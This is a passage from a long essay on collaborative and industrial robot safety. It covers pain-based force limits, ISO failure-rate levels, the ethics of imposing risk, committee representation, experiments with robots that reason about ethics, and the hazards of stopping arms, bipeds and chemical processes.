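Most people would already feel slight pain at a limit set at "the onset of pain". Zimmermann (2024), in *Occupational Safety in Collaborative Robot Applications*, gives the limit as the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, which means that three quarters of the people tested had thresholds at or below it. The Mainz results for the jaw muscle are consistent with this, with a median threshold of 66 newtons per square centimetre and a limit of 110. To spare three quarters of people any pain, the committee would have had to choose the 25th percentile.

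No measurement determined that choice. IFA's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) says only that specific values "were selected from the data distribution". Han and colleagues defend the 75th percentile partly because the worst effect in their own tests was reddened skin, which occurred in two cases. Their defence is reasonable for a limit meant to prevent injury but weak for one meant to prevent pain.

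The choice also affects men and women differently. Behrens and colleagues found that women had lower thresholds in several regions, including the breastbone, upper arm and thigh, though not at the fingertips. Their model estimates the share of people who feel pain at or below a force of *y* newtons as

F(y) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ln y − β₀ − β₁x)/α</sup>),

where *x* is 0 for a group of women and 1 for a group of men. The other values come from the measurements. For slow pinching at the breastbone, β₀ is 3.61, β₁ is 0.64 and α is 0.30. The proposed limit there is 80 newtons, which assumes that 70% of the workforce is male. Since ln 80 is about 4.38, the exponent for women is −(4.38 − 3.61)/0.30, or about −2.57, and F is about 0.93. The table applies the same calculation to two other proposed limits.

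| Contact at the proposed limit | Women who feel pain | Men who feel pain |
|---|---|---|
| Breastbone pinched at 80 N | 93% | 61% |
| Upper arm struck at 110 N | 90% | 49% |
| Fingertip struck at 390 N | 75% | 75% |

An integrator could recalculate the limit for the people who work in a particular cell. If they were all women, the 75th percentile for the breastbone would be about 51 newtons. If the firm wanted no more than one woman in ten to feel pain, the limit would be about 19 newtons, and the arm would have to move at less than a quarter of the speed that 80 newtons allows. Behrens and colleagues did not test women's chest muscles, "out of respect for personal boundaries", so the proposed limits for that muscle are based only on data from men.

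ISO's listed sources for its 2016 specification include a 1988 report on the body mass of male military aviators. Unlike biases in the data that put smaller people at risk, this one gives some protection to anyone whose forearm is lighter than a male pilot's, because assuming a heavier forearm lowers the permitted speed.

#### People the tests left out

IFA calls the Mainz volunteers representative, but they were all healthy. DGUV warns that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". Han and colleagues excluded anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma, or a disorder of the nerves, muscles or joints. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, from the same research group, lists similar exclusions and also rules out people with metal implants. These exclusions protect volunteers and keep medical conditions from skewing the results, but many people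 in an ordinary factory have at least one of them.

For some workers, pain is a poor warning of injury. Diabetes can dull pain by damaging nerves, and it can also slow healing. Someone who takes blood thinners may bruise at a force that hardly hurts. The Mainz study found that age had little effect on pain, but older people often have thinner skin and weaker bones, so a barely painful knock may injure them more. The main argument for the pain limit is that pain starts at a lower force than injury does, but nobody has measured how wide that margin is for these workers.

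### How often may a safeguard fail?

Even a well-chosen limit protects people only while the sensors and switches that enforce it work, so somebody has to decide how often they may fail. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, sorts safety functions into five *performance levels*, from a to e. Each level sets a range for the average rate of dangerous failures, those that leave the function unable to protect anyone. The rate must be below three per million hours at level c, one per million hours at level d and one per ten million hours at level e.

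The designer finds the required level by asking how badly the hazard could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. If the palletising arm could fracture a skull, operators pass through the gate several times an hour, and nobody could dodge the arm, the gate's interlock needs level e. If someone goes in only once a week, level d is enough, so that person gets a less reliable safeguard even though the arm could hurt them just as badly. If the worst outcome is a bruise, the method never requires more than level c.

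For robots, ISO has made many of these decisions itself. IDEC, which makes safety switches, says that the 2025 edition of ISO's robot safety standard has a binding annex on the performance of safety functions. A robot's mass, maximum force and maximum speed determine which of the standard's two classes it belongs to.

These rates look different to an operator and to a committee that writes rules for all the cells. Suppose 1,000 palletising cells each run for 4,000 hours a year, or 4 million hours in total. At the upper limit of level d, about four gates a year would fail dangerously. Level e would cut that to fewer than one every two years. A failed gate hurts someone only if she relies on it before anyone notices the fault. An operator might reasonably ignore the chance that her own gate fails in a given year, which is below 1 in 250, but the committee should expect some failures every year.

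Engineers also consider what is practical when they set a maximum rate of dangerous failures. In ELE Times, one engineer explained how such a rate was chosen. One dangerous failure per two million hours would have been enough to do better than average, but the engineer also compared the figure with what designs with two redundant channels usually achieve. A single channel could reach the chosen rate if its parts ran for an average of 62 years before failing dangerously and its self-tests caught 90% of such failures. The engineer wanted to write this down "while I still remember the reasoning", which suggests that the reasons for a safety figure can easily be lost.

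Standards writers call the risk that remains *tolerable risk*. A joint guide from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, defines this as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. KANBrief (2010) similarly describes keeping the strain of a collision "within a tolerable range". The definition does not specify who decides what society accepts, and the people who formally accept a risk are often not the ones who work next to the robot.

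### When is it fair to impose a risk?

The simplest justification is that the operator consented, because she knows the arm may bump her and she took the job. But her consent is much weaker than that of the volunteers in the pain tests. An ethics committee approved those tests, and an insurer covered any injuries. Volunteers could refuse to sign the consent form without giving a reason and could end each test the moment it hurt. An operator who turns down a shift beside the arm may lose pay or her job. The firm could give her some of the same protection by letting her move to other work without penalty and by putting a stop button within reach.

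Consent also matters less if the person who takes the risk gains nothing from it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, and that others may override this right only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. An operator who no longer has to lift hundreds of 5 kg boxes a day benefits from the arm, so a small chance of a bump could be part of a fair exchange. Running the arm faster is harder to defend if it bumps her more often and only the firm's owners get the extra income.

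People disagree most about whether cost should count. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him at once, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what the technician suffers, however many viewers there are. By the same reasoning, delivering boxes slightly sooner cannot justify a serious injury to the operator, however many customers benefit.

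This reasoning would forbid almost everything, even delivering the boxes by lorry, if it were applied to every small chance of harm. The law therefore usually lets employers consider cost, but gives more weight to safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an English court held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Owen-Hill appeals to a related rule, that risk should be as low as reasonably achievable.

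This seems the best position for robots as well. A firm can consider cost when choosing between two equally safe layouts or deciding whether to remove a very small risk. But if it lets a robot arm hurt people to save a few seconds per pallet, the firm gains output while they bear the pain, and showing that the total benefits exceed the total harm should not be enough to justify this.

### Who sits on the committees?

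ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and any of them may join a technical committee whose subject interests it. International organizations, including non-governmental ones, can also take part. Owen-Hill reports that in 2019 the robotics committee had members from 27 countries, a chairperson from the robot maker ABB and a secretary from the Swedish standards body. Anyone with a significant interest can apply through their national body.

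In practice, open membership favors people whose employers pay for their time. Drafting the 2025 robot standard took nearly eight years. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) quotes Burnstein, the president of A3, as saying that his association had "played a pivotal role" alongside hundreds of experts. A committee needs engineers who know how quickly a loaded arm can stop. But their employers lose sales when limits make robots slow, and the people whom robots bump rarely take part in the drafting.

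Workers have some indirect representation. Germany's accident insurers paid for both the Mainz and the Fraunhofer studies and passed the results to the standards committees. Employers fund these insurers, but representatives of employers and workers govern them jointly. The German commission KAN also includes trade unions. The trade union confederation ETUC can comment on draft standards at European level but has no vote. Accident insurers have good reason to prevent injuries because they pay for treatment. They have less reason to worry about a daily bump that hurts but never leads to a claim, so workers most need to speak for themselves about this kind of contact.

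Representation inside the factory may matter more, because the integrator and the employer choose the task, the layout and the actual speed. ISO's limits are maximums, so a firm can always set lower ones. Operators can also tell the integrator about problems that a standards committee couldn't know about, such as an arm that catches people's elbows when they reach for the label printer.

### Excluding and tracking workers

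Employers can also reduce risk by changing who works beside the robot. If the operator with the healing rib tells her manager about the injury, the firm can slow the arm or move her elsewhere. Moving her is usually cheaper, but she may lose a bonus or a job she likes. Workers who expect this will hide their conditions, and the limits will protect them less. A firm that wants workers to disclose their conditions should guarantee workers' pay and try adjusting the arm first.

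Tracking workers to keep them safe can also reduce their privacy. A light curtain detects only that something has crossed it, but a system that slows the arm as people approach has to follow their movements. The controller that Parma and colleagues tested tracked 18 points on a person's body, and another method from the previous section builds a heatmap of where operators stand. A manager could use the same data to time toilet breaks or compare how quickly people work. The robot needs only the distance to the nearest person, so the system can discard the images after calculating it and keep any longer-term records without names. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, before it introduces equipment that can monitor workers' behavior or performance.

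People also change their behavior to suit the machine, a worry about envelopes that Robbins took from Floridi. If the palletising arm slows whenever someone comes within a metre, operators who want to finish the pallet will learn to stay back, move slowly and avoid reaching for things, even though no rule requires it. The engineers set out to adapt the workplace to the robot's limited abilities, but they have also changed how the operators behave.

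Some adaptation to machines is harmless. People wait for lifts and keep their hands away from hot stoves, and an operator who waits two seconds at a gate loses very little. Adaptation becomes objectionable when she has to hold an awkward posture all day or gets the blame for every stop the arm makes. Engineers can often avoid this, for example by moving the label printer out of the arm's path so that she can reach it without slowing the arm.

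## Would a robot that reasons about ethics do better?

A fixed limit applies to everyone who comes near the robot, including people the limit doesn't suit. A robot that could predict how each of its actions would affect the people around it, and rank the results by moral rules, might adapt its behavior to each case. It would be what Moor called an explicit ethical agent. Roboticists built a few simple machines of this kind in the 2010s, and the experiments are useful because they put a robot in situations that factory designers try to prevent.

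### Asimov's First Law and a hole in the floor

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot a *consequence engine*, which simulates the robot and its surroundings while it moves. The engine simulates each action the robot could take next and rates the resulting danger to the robot and to any person nearby from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A layer of rules then chooses among the actions.

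To explain the rules, Winfield and colleagues imagine a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four options.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

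If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. In this case it turns right and bumps into her, because a slow collision is less dangerous for her than a fall.

This closely matches the First Law of Robotics, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942. Under the First Law, a robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires robots to obey people unless that would break the First, and the Third requires them to protect themselves unless that would break either of the others. In *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, Sharkey (2017) notes that many of Asimov's stories are about the trouble these laws cause, and that there is no simple way to turn them into a program. The robot would have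 to recognise harm, which can be psychological or long delayed, and foresee the consequences of everything it did.

The First Law includes a duty to help, so the robot can't always obey the law by standing still. In the table, standing still gets the worst possible score for the person, even though the robot did nothing to create the danger.

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?*, Winfield argues that it is practical to start with consequences because a simulation can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build in duties or virtues. That may be true of duties in general, but a duty not to hit anyone is fairly easy to build in once an engineer translates it into a minimum distance, as the makers of safety filters do.

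### One person in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested their rule with e-pucks, which are wheeled robots about the size of an ice-hockey puck. One robot, A, had the consequence engine, and another, H, stood in for the person. H could steer around obstacles but could not detect the hole, a virtual 60 cm square in a 220 by 180 cm arena. The researchers programmed the hole's position into A's simulation and used a camera system to track the robots. The engine ran on a laptop and could simulate about 300 seconds of movement every half-second. Each prediction covered the next 10 seconds, so A could compare about 30 actions before it had to choose again.

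On its own, A always avoided the hole. In every run where H headed for the hole, A left its own path and moved close to H, which triggered H's collision avoidance and turned H away. A then carried on to its goal.

The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, which started as far from the hole as H did. Winfield (2014) gives the counts for the 33 runs in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*. Robot A saved one of the two in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 runs (42%), it saved neither, although it had enough time to save one.

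The videos showed that A dithered. It would start towards one robot and then turn towards the other, until it was too late to reach either. The two dangers were almost equal, and A's controller kept no record of what it had been doing. The engine compared the actions afresh every half-second, so a small change in position could reverse its ranking. The rescues depended on luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and A went on to save that robot.

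A rule for breaking ties would probably have prevented most of the dithering. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left one out because they thought it should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already supplied one in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot that faces two equal harms picks one at random and sticks to its choice. Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist could accept this, since they think the duty in such a case is only to save one or the other. The 14 failures are therefore stronger evidence against this program than against ethical reasoning in general.

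Even with a perfect tie-break, A would usually have failed to save one of the two. A low rail around the hole would have turned both away in every run, without A having to predict anything. The comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, who wanted to study rescue, but somebody can usually put a rail around every hole in a factory, though not in a city.

### What a proof can cover

Thirty-three runs are weak evidence of what a robot will do in a situation nobody has tried. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) therefore used *model checking*, in which software works through every possible run of a program and tests whether a stated property always holds. They rewrote the consequence engine and placed it in a much simpler world, a grid of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot could cross the grid in a straight line in one move.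 At each step, each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

Dennis and colleagues used the checker to confirm that the robot always reached its goal. They also confirmed that if the robot had registered that a person was in danger, and had a safe path to that person, the person never fell in. But they could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because one of the two people did so with a probability of about 72%. The other person never fell in.

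The robot's first move caused the failure. The robot could not detect that anyone was in danger until one of the people had moved, so it began by going to the far corner, the square nearest its goal that it could safely reach. This put the hole between the robot and the second person, so when she started towards the hole, the robot could not reach her without falling in first.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine separately from any world. They gave it four abstract actions and assigned each one a random combination of four possible outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. Each action can have any of 16 combinations, so the four actions give 16⁴, or 65,536, cases. In every case, the engine chose an action that would drop a person into the hole only if all the other actions would do so too.

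No number of trials with real robots could establish this as firmly as the proof does. But the proof covers only the engine's choice, not the predictions behind it. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a person will stop at the edge, the engine will choose correctly from a list of wrongly predicted outcomes. People also have to set the order of priorities beforehand, as they do a force limit, because the engine cannot work out from first principles whether a bruise for a person matters more than the loss of the robot.

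Dennis and colleagues state another limit: the engine evaluates one action at a time, so it can't detect when an action that is harmless now will lead to a state in which every remaining action is bad. The move to the far corner seems to be an example. It broke no rule, since nobody was in danger yet, but it left the robot unable to help.

Designers who worked backwards from the bad states would have found this one before the robot moved. They could have barred the robot from the far corner of the grid while anyone stood within reach of the hole, or covered the hole.

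A robot could also look further ahead, but the work grows quickly because each action can be followed by many others. A's half-second was enough for about 30 predictions. Trying every pair of successive actions would take about 900, and every sequence of three about 27,000. Faster computers and better search methods have greatly reduced this problem since 2014, but the robot still has to predict what people will do at each step, and those predictions get worse further ahead. The designer of a robot cell can do the search before anyone is near the robot.

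### Turning the machinery against people

A robot that predicts people's behavior in order to help them could also use the predictions to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with two humanoid robots in a version of the shell game, where a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot played the human and had to go to one of two buttons. The other was her assistant, and the researchers told it which button was correct.

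About once a second, the assistant worked out which button the player was heading for. It then predicted the result of five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing at either button. It scored each result by how far the player would end up from the wrong button, on a curve that rises from about 0.08 at the button to almost 1 a metre away. This score is *q*<sub>h</sub>, and the same score for the assistant's own final position is *q*<sub>r</sub>. A single line of code set which quantity the assistant tried to maximise.

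| Quantity maximized | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| *q*<sub>h</sub> | Pointed out the correct button when the player headed for the wrong one |
| *q*<sub>r</sub> | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the player did |
| −*q*<sub>h</sub> | Pointed to the wrong button when the player headed for the correct one |

The rest of the program was the same in all three versions. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that anyone who can build an ethical robot can easily build an unethical one, and that legislation rather than engineering should prevent this. They considered requiring robots to verify their rules with a secure server before running, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker.

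Their argument applies to almost any capable machine, so it can't be a decisive objection to ethical robots, but it does point to an advantage of simpler ones. Someone who broke into the controller of a palletising arm behind a light curtain could make the arm more dangerous by raising its speed limit, but could hardly aim it at anybody, because the curtain detects only that something has crossed it. A controller that tracks 18 points on an operator's body to keep the arm away from her has the information needed to steer the arm towards her. This is a good reason to keep some of the protection in the hardware, since changing the software can't strengthen a weak motor or take down a fence.

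### Safe robots or moral agents?

Hardly anyone has proposed ethical reasoning for a robot arm that stacks boxes. The dispute among philosophers and roboticists is mostly about robots that work outside factories.

Allen and colleagues, who included Wallach, argued that household and hospital robots would need more than ordinary product safety because, unlike industrial robots, they meet untrained people in uncontrolled settings. Hundreds of engineers may work on a complex machine, and different firms may build its parts, so perhaps nobody fully understands how it will respond to something new. If its makers can't foresee a situation, they can't decide in advance what the machine should do, so it has to assess its options itself.

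Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz went further in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014) and described what the machine would need. They divide human moral competence into four parts: a system of norms with the language to express it, moral cognition and affect, moral decision-making and action, and moral communication. According to Sharkey, Malle thinks that norms are too subtle and context-dependent to program in beforehand, so a robot would have to learn them, partly from people's corrections. This is probably the best argument on their side, because a fixed limit can cover only the cases that somebody has described, and nobody can write down everything that counts as rude, intrusive or unkind in a family's kitchen.

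In *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, Scheutz (2017) called the need for such agents urgent and said that no cognitive architecture of the time had even rudimentary moral competence. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two attempts to build such competence into a physical robot before their own latest work: the experiment with the hole, and a robot by Susan and Michael Anderson that decided whether to remind a patient to take medicine and whether to report a refusal.

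#### The case for guards and sensors

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, think there is no good justification for building robots that reason about ethics. Engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or restricting where people use them. Lift doors have sensors, lawnmowers have guards over their blades, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see no reason to treat robots differently.

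Scheutz wrote that any ordinary situation can become morally charged if a robot's action or inaction could harm someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that, by that reasoning, industrial robots would have to become moral agents too, since they work near people and have killed some. If harm includes the misuse of personal data, so would an internet-connected kettle, which they find "simply untenable". They think Scheutz confuses being in a morally charged situation with having a moral role in it. Their example is Corti, software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on the calls, but the software only advises a human operator, who decides what to do. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

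Several machine ethicists answered these critics in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. Fabio Fossa's reply is the hardest to dismiss. He imagines a robot that feeds a very ill woman. She is lucid and decides to stop eating, but the robot keeps feeding her without physically injuring her. The robot is safe, yet it seems to wrong her. Guards and sensors would not help, because the problem is that the robot is feeding her at all.

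Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that ethics is more than safety, so they could say that a nurse should have this job, or at least make this decision. That would be best if a nurse were available, but the Andersons point to the shortage of carers, and think it better to develop machines that can do such work ethically than to leave it undone. Fossa also doubts that firms will decide which tasks to automate on purely moral grounds. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people will keep robots out of roles that call for moral judgment. If they will, nobody needs to build moral judgment into robots.

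#### Keeping robots out of some roles

Sharkey wants people to make that choice deliberately. She doubts that keeping someone out of a hole is an ethical decision, because it takes only an understanding of the physical surroundings. She thinks moral competence is for situations that are ambiguous, depend on reading people correctly, and have no single right answer. A robot teacher, for example, has to decide when to praise a child and when to restrain one, and even a robot bartender might have to decide whom to refuse a drink. Sharkey would keep robots out of such roles, and she warns that calling a machine "ethical" makes it easier for people to overlook their own responsibility for what it does.

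Part of her argument is out of date because it depended on what machines could do in 2017. She wrote that no artificial system had come close to the competence Malle described. Language models can now discuss a moral case in ordinary words and give reasons for a verdict, and developers have begun to use them to judge whether a robot's action is physically safe. Robots no longer lack a moral vocabulary, but whether they can reliably pick out the facts that matter in a crowded room and act on them is a separate question. Her point about responsibility still holds, because a firm that puts a robot in charge of children is answerable for the result, however well the robot can justify its decisions.

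Despite his experiments, Winfield shares some of the critics' doubts. In Poulsen and colleagues, he agrees that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable and remains sceptical about using them in the real world. In 2019 he knew of only a few laboratory prototypes. But he rejects the idea that such robots merely add safety. A person who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole acts out of care for the child, and he thinks a robot that does the same carries out its designers' good intentions, though by that reasoning so does a well-placed fence.

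### Which industrial tasks need it?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins mention industrial robots mainly to challenge Scheutz, but their example also raises the question of whether such robots would benefit from ethical reasoning. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, argues that if a machine works in a limited domain with a manageable set of moral rules, its designers can always build in the right responses, and the machine needs to reason only about the facts. In his view, explicit moral reasoning becomes necessary when a robot can learn about and act in any domain. By this standard, robots that weld, paint, assemble or palletise don't need it.

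To choose between the two operators caught in the palletising cell, one pinned by the arm and the other crouching behind it, an arm with a consequence engine would have to detect both people, estimate what pressing on, backing off and holding still would do to each of them, and compare the injuries. If these came out nearly equal, it might switch back and forth as A did, and hurt both. But an arm with sensors good enough for this comparison could have detected two people in the cell and stopped before it pinned anybody. The exception would be a sudden failure, such as a broken joint, and then the arm might have neither the time to reason nor the means to act on its conclusion.

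Some factory decisions do have the ambiguity that Sharkey describes. Suppose a program divides work among the operators and the robots. It could give the heaviest boxes to the strongest person every day, which is efficient, or have everyone take turns. People can reasonably disagree about which is fairer. But the decision isn't urgent, so a supervisor can make it with the operators and have the program apply it.

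Ethical reasoning could also work inside fixed limits. In Poulsen and colleagues, Adam Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and go faster, but locks her out of the controls if she is about to hit something. The built-in safety always overrides the ethical choice. A robot arm could similarly slow down for an operator who seemed uneasy beside it, but never exceed the force limit, even for one who seemed confident. This probably doesn't require a machine that reasons about the operator's feelings, since a speed dial she could turn down herself would do much the same.

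Emergency work inside a plant is the strongest candidate for a robot that reasons about ethics. Suppose a firm sends a robot into a chemical works after an explosion to bring out casualties. No person can follow it, and the radio link may fail. The robot has a duty to help, and it may find two people when it can carry only one. A remote operator should choose while the link holds, but the firm also needs to give the robot a rule for when the link fails, even if the rule is only to pick one person rather than turn back. This robot is more like Dignum's search-and-rescue robots than like an arm that stacks boxes.

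## What if stopping the robot causes harm?

Most safeguards in a robot cell work by stopping the arm, so they are safe only if stopping it is harmless. In some industrial situations, stopping the arm causes harm, and redesign fixes some of these situations much better than others.

### A person pinned by a stopped arm

On 21 July 1984, a hydraulic robot in an American die-casting plant pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel post. According to the *Fatal Accident Summary Report* by NIOSH, the US occupational safety institute, the robot stalled against his body but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague at the next machine heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Workers struggled with the robot's hand-held controller, then fetched one from another robot and used it to move the machine off him. He died five days later of brain damage. X-rays were negative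 and he had no visible crushing injuries. His family refused an autopsy, but the most likely explanation is that he could not breathe.

The pressure did the damage after the robot had stopped. A modern electric arm usually locks its brakes when it stops, so it keeps squeezing whatever it has trapped. At the forearm stiffness used for contact limits, 40 N/mm, a robot that stops 4 mm into a forearm keeps pressing with 160 newtons. Volunteers in the pain tests could end each test as soon as it hurt, so those tests provide little evidence about fifteen minutes of steady pressure.

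An arm that backs away automatically might free the person, but it might also make things worse. In the two-operator case, it would hit the operator crouching behind it. If a forearm is caught in the crook between two links of the arm, pulling the gripper back may fold the links more tightly. *SafePR* (2025) addresses this problem in a parallel robot, in which several jointed legs drive one platform. After a collision, the robot retreats along the line of the contact force, but if a leg has clamped someone, it opens that leg. A neural network first has to classify the contact, and an error can lead to the wrong movement. Making the robot easy to push may not free the person either. In tests for *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), a "zero-g" mode, in which the motors only carry the robot's own weight, did not end a clamping contact.

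People may therefore have to move the arm themselves. ISO (1992) had a clause on emergency movement. The 2011 edition required makers to build robots whose joints people could move without drive power in an emergency. Where practicable, one person had to be able to do this alone. Both parts of ISO (2025) have clauses on such movement.

How easy this is depends on the robot. Universal Robots' *Movement Without Drive Power* explains that each joint brake in the company's arms has a friction clutch, which slips if someone pushes hard enough. On the robots covered by ABB's *Emergency safety information* (2020), a rescuer presses an emergency stop, finds the brake-release panel and holds down the button for one joint. The joint may then move fast and in an unexpected direction, and ABB warns rescuers to check first that the arm's weight will not increase the pressure on the trapped person. If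 15 kg of arm and load came to rest on the trapped forearm, their weight would add about 147 newtons to the 160 already pressing on it.

Only small robots are light enough to push by hand. ABB says that larger ones may need an overhead crane, which rescuers should have ready before they release the brakes. Lasting brain damage begins after roughly four minutes without oxygen, so a crane at the far end of the hall may come too late.

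Prevention works much better. Engineers had put up the steel post to stop the arm if it went out of control, but NIOSH pointed out that such posts can create gaps where a person gets trapped. ISO now has a clause on preventing trapping inside the safeguarded space, and it refers designers to ISO 13854, which sets 500 mm as the minimum gap to avoid crushing a person's body. If every post and wall stands at least that far beyond the arm's reach, the arm can't pin a body against them. A pallet or conveyor has to stand closer, so the integrator needs other protection there.

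The plant also had openings of 32 and 19 inches beside its safety rail, which the employer later closed with a fence. NIOSH thought the operator's own behavior might have been the major factor, because less than three weeks earlier he had finished a course that forbade entering the robot's area. But the training had not kept him out, which is also a strong argument for the fence.

### A robot that falls when the power goes off

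When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes normally hold it up, but a two-legged walking robot falls over. An object is *statically stable* while its centre of mass is above the area that its feet enclose. As a two-legged robot walks, its centre of mass regularly moves outside that area, and its next step keeps it from falling. This *dynamic stability* requires working motors, sensors and software.

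A rigid pole that pivots at its foot gives a rough idea of how fast such a robot falls. If its centre of mass is at height *l*, a small lean θ<sub>0</sub> grows as

θ(t) = θ<sub>0</sub> cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(l/g).

For a centre of mass 0.9 metres up, τ is about 0.30 seconds, and a lean of 1° grows to 30° in about 1.2 seconds. A real robot might fall sooner because its unpowered knees would buckle.

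The same quantity determines where a walking robot must step to stop. In this simple model, it must put its foot a distance vτ ahead of its centre of mass, at a point called the *capture point*. At 0.5 m/s, that distance is 15 cm. If the stop freezes the legs in mid-step, the foot can't reach that point, and the robot falls even though its motors are still on.

Ordinary machine safety assumes that a machine without power is harmless, but a walking biped can fall if its power is cut. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". In a Siemens reference design, two monitored switches cut the power in an emergency, with a rate of about one dangerous failure per 690 million hours. A biped can't use these switches while it is walking, and nobody has established a comparable figure for the software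 that keeps it upright.

The Siemens researchers put a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres with a light curtain across the open side. The table shows how long each stage of a stop took or was expected to take.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects someone | 11 ms |
| Signal enters the safety controller | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
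| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms |
| Robot's computer handles it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced halt | 300–1000 ms |

Engineers can assess the first four stages with established methods, but the last two, which take up most of the time, have no certification. The worst case is about 1.1 seconds. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace, even without allowing for reaching or for the robot walking towards her.

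Ding and colleagues also cut off the safety signal in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes in twelve trials are encouraging, but they are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. The trials did not test what happens when the balancing software fails.

#### What ISO is proposing

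The standard for such robots is still in preparation. According to the proposal submitted to ISO, there is a gap between existing standards. The one for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and the standard for service robots does not apply in factories. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, helped propose the new standard.

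The result, ISO 25785-1, will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels as well as bipeds. A second part will deal with installing them in workplaces.

By mid-2026 the first part was a committee draft that national members were reviewing and could still change. In October, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) described the rules for humanoids working without fences as nowhere near ready, although companies expected to take the robots out of their cages within 18 months.

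#### Stopping with the power on

The main solution is a *category 1 stop*, which keeps the motors powered until the machine stops, then cuts the power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes such a stop on Digit, which stays powered until it can stop without falling over. ISO's vocabulary allows for this. According to a 2020 ISO draft, some safe states exist only while something continuously controls the machine.

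However, this makes safety depend on parts that may have failed. If the operator pressed the button because the balancing software was faulty, the robot still needs that software to work for another second to stop safely. Ding and colleagues add that stopping too abruptly can itself topple the robot.

Sitting down is a better solution, because a robot that can stay seated without power has a harmless resting state again. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that the latest model, Digit 5, moves out of a person's way, stops or sits, depending on the human presence it detects. But the robot still needs power and a working controller to sit down. Until makers can show that sitting down almost never fails, a fence that keeps people farther away than the robot could fall is probably better protection.

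### Processes that cannot simply halt

In a chemical plant, a dangerous reaction may continue after every machine has stopped. In 2007, an explosion at T2 Laboratories in Florida killed four people and injured 32. The US Chemical Safety Board (2009) concluded in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* that the reactor had probably lost its cooling while making a petrol additive. The reaction produced its own heat, so turning off the heater could not stop it, and the cooling system had no backup.

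No robot was involved, but suppose an arm feeds powder into a similar reactor and the emergency stop cuts power to the whole cell, including the cooling pump. Pressing the button to save somebody from the arm could then cause an explosion. The obvious fix is to put the pump on a separate circuit that the button doesn't cut, with a backup. The button would then stop the arm without stopping the cooling, so the cell would have a harmless response again.

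Engineers can also change the reaction. If cooling fails completely, the temperature rises by about

ΔT = fH/c,

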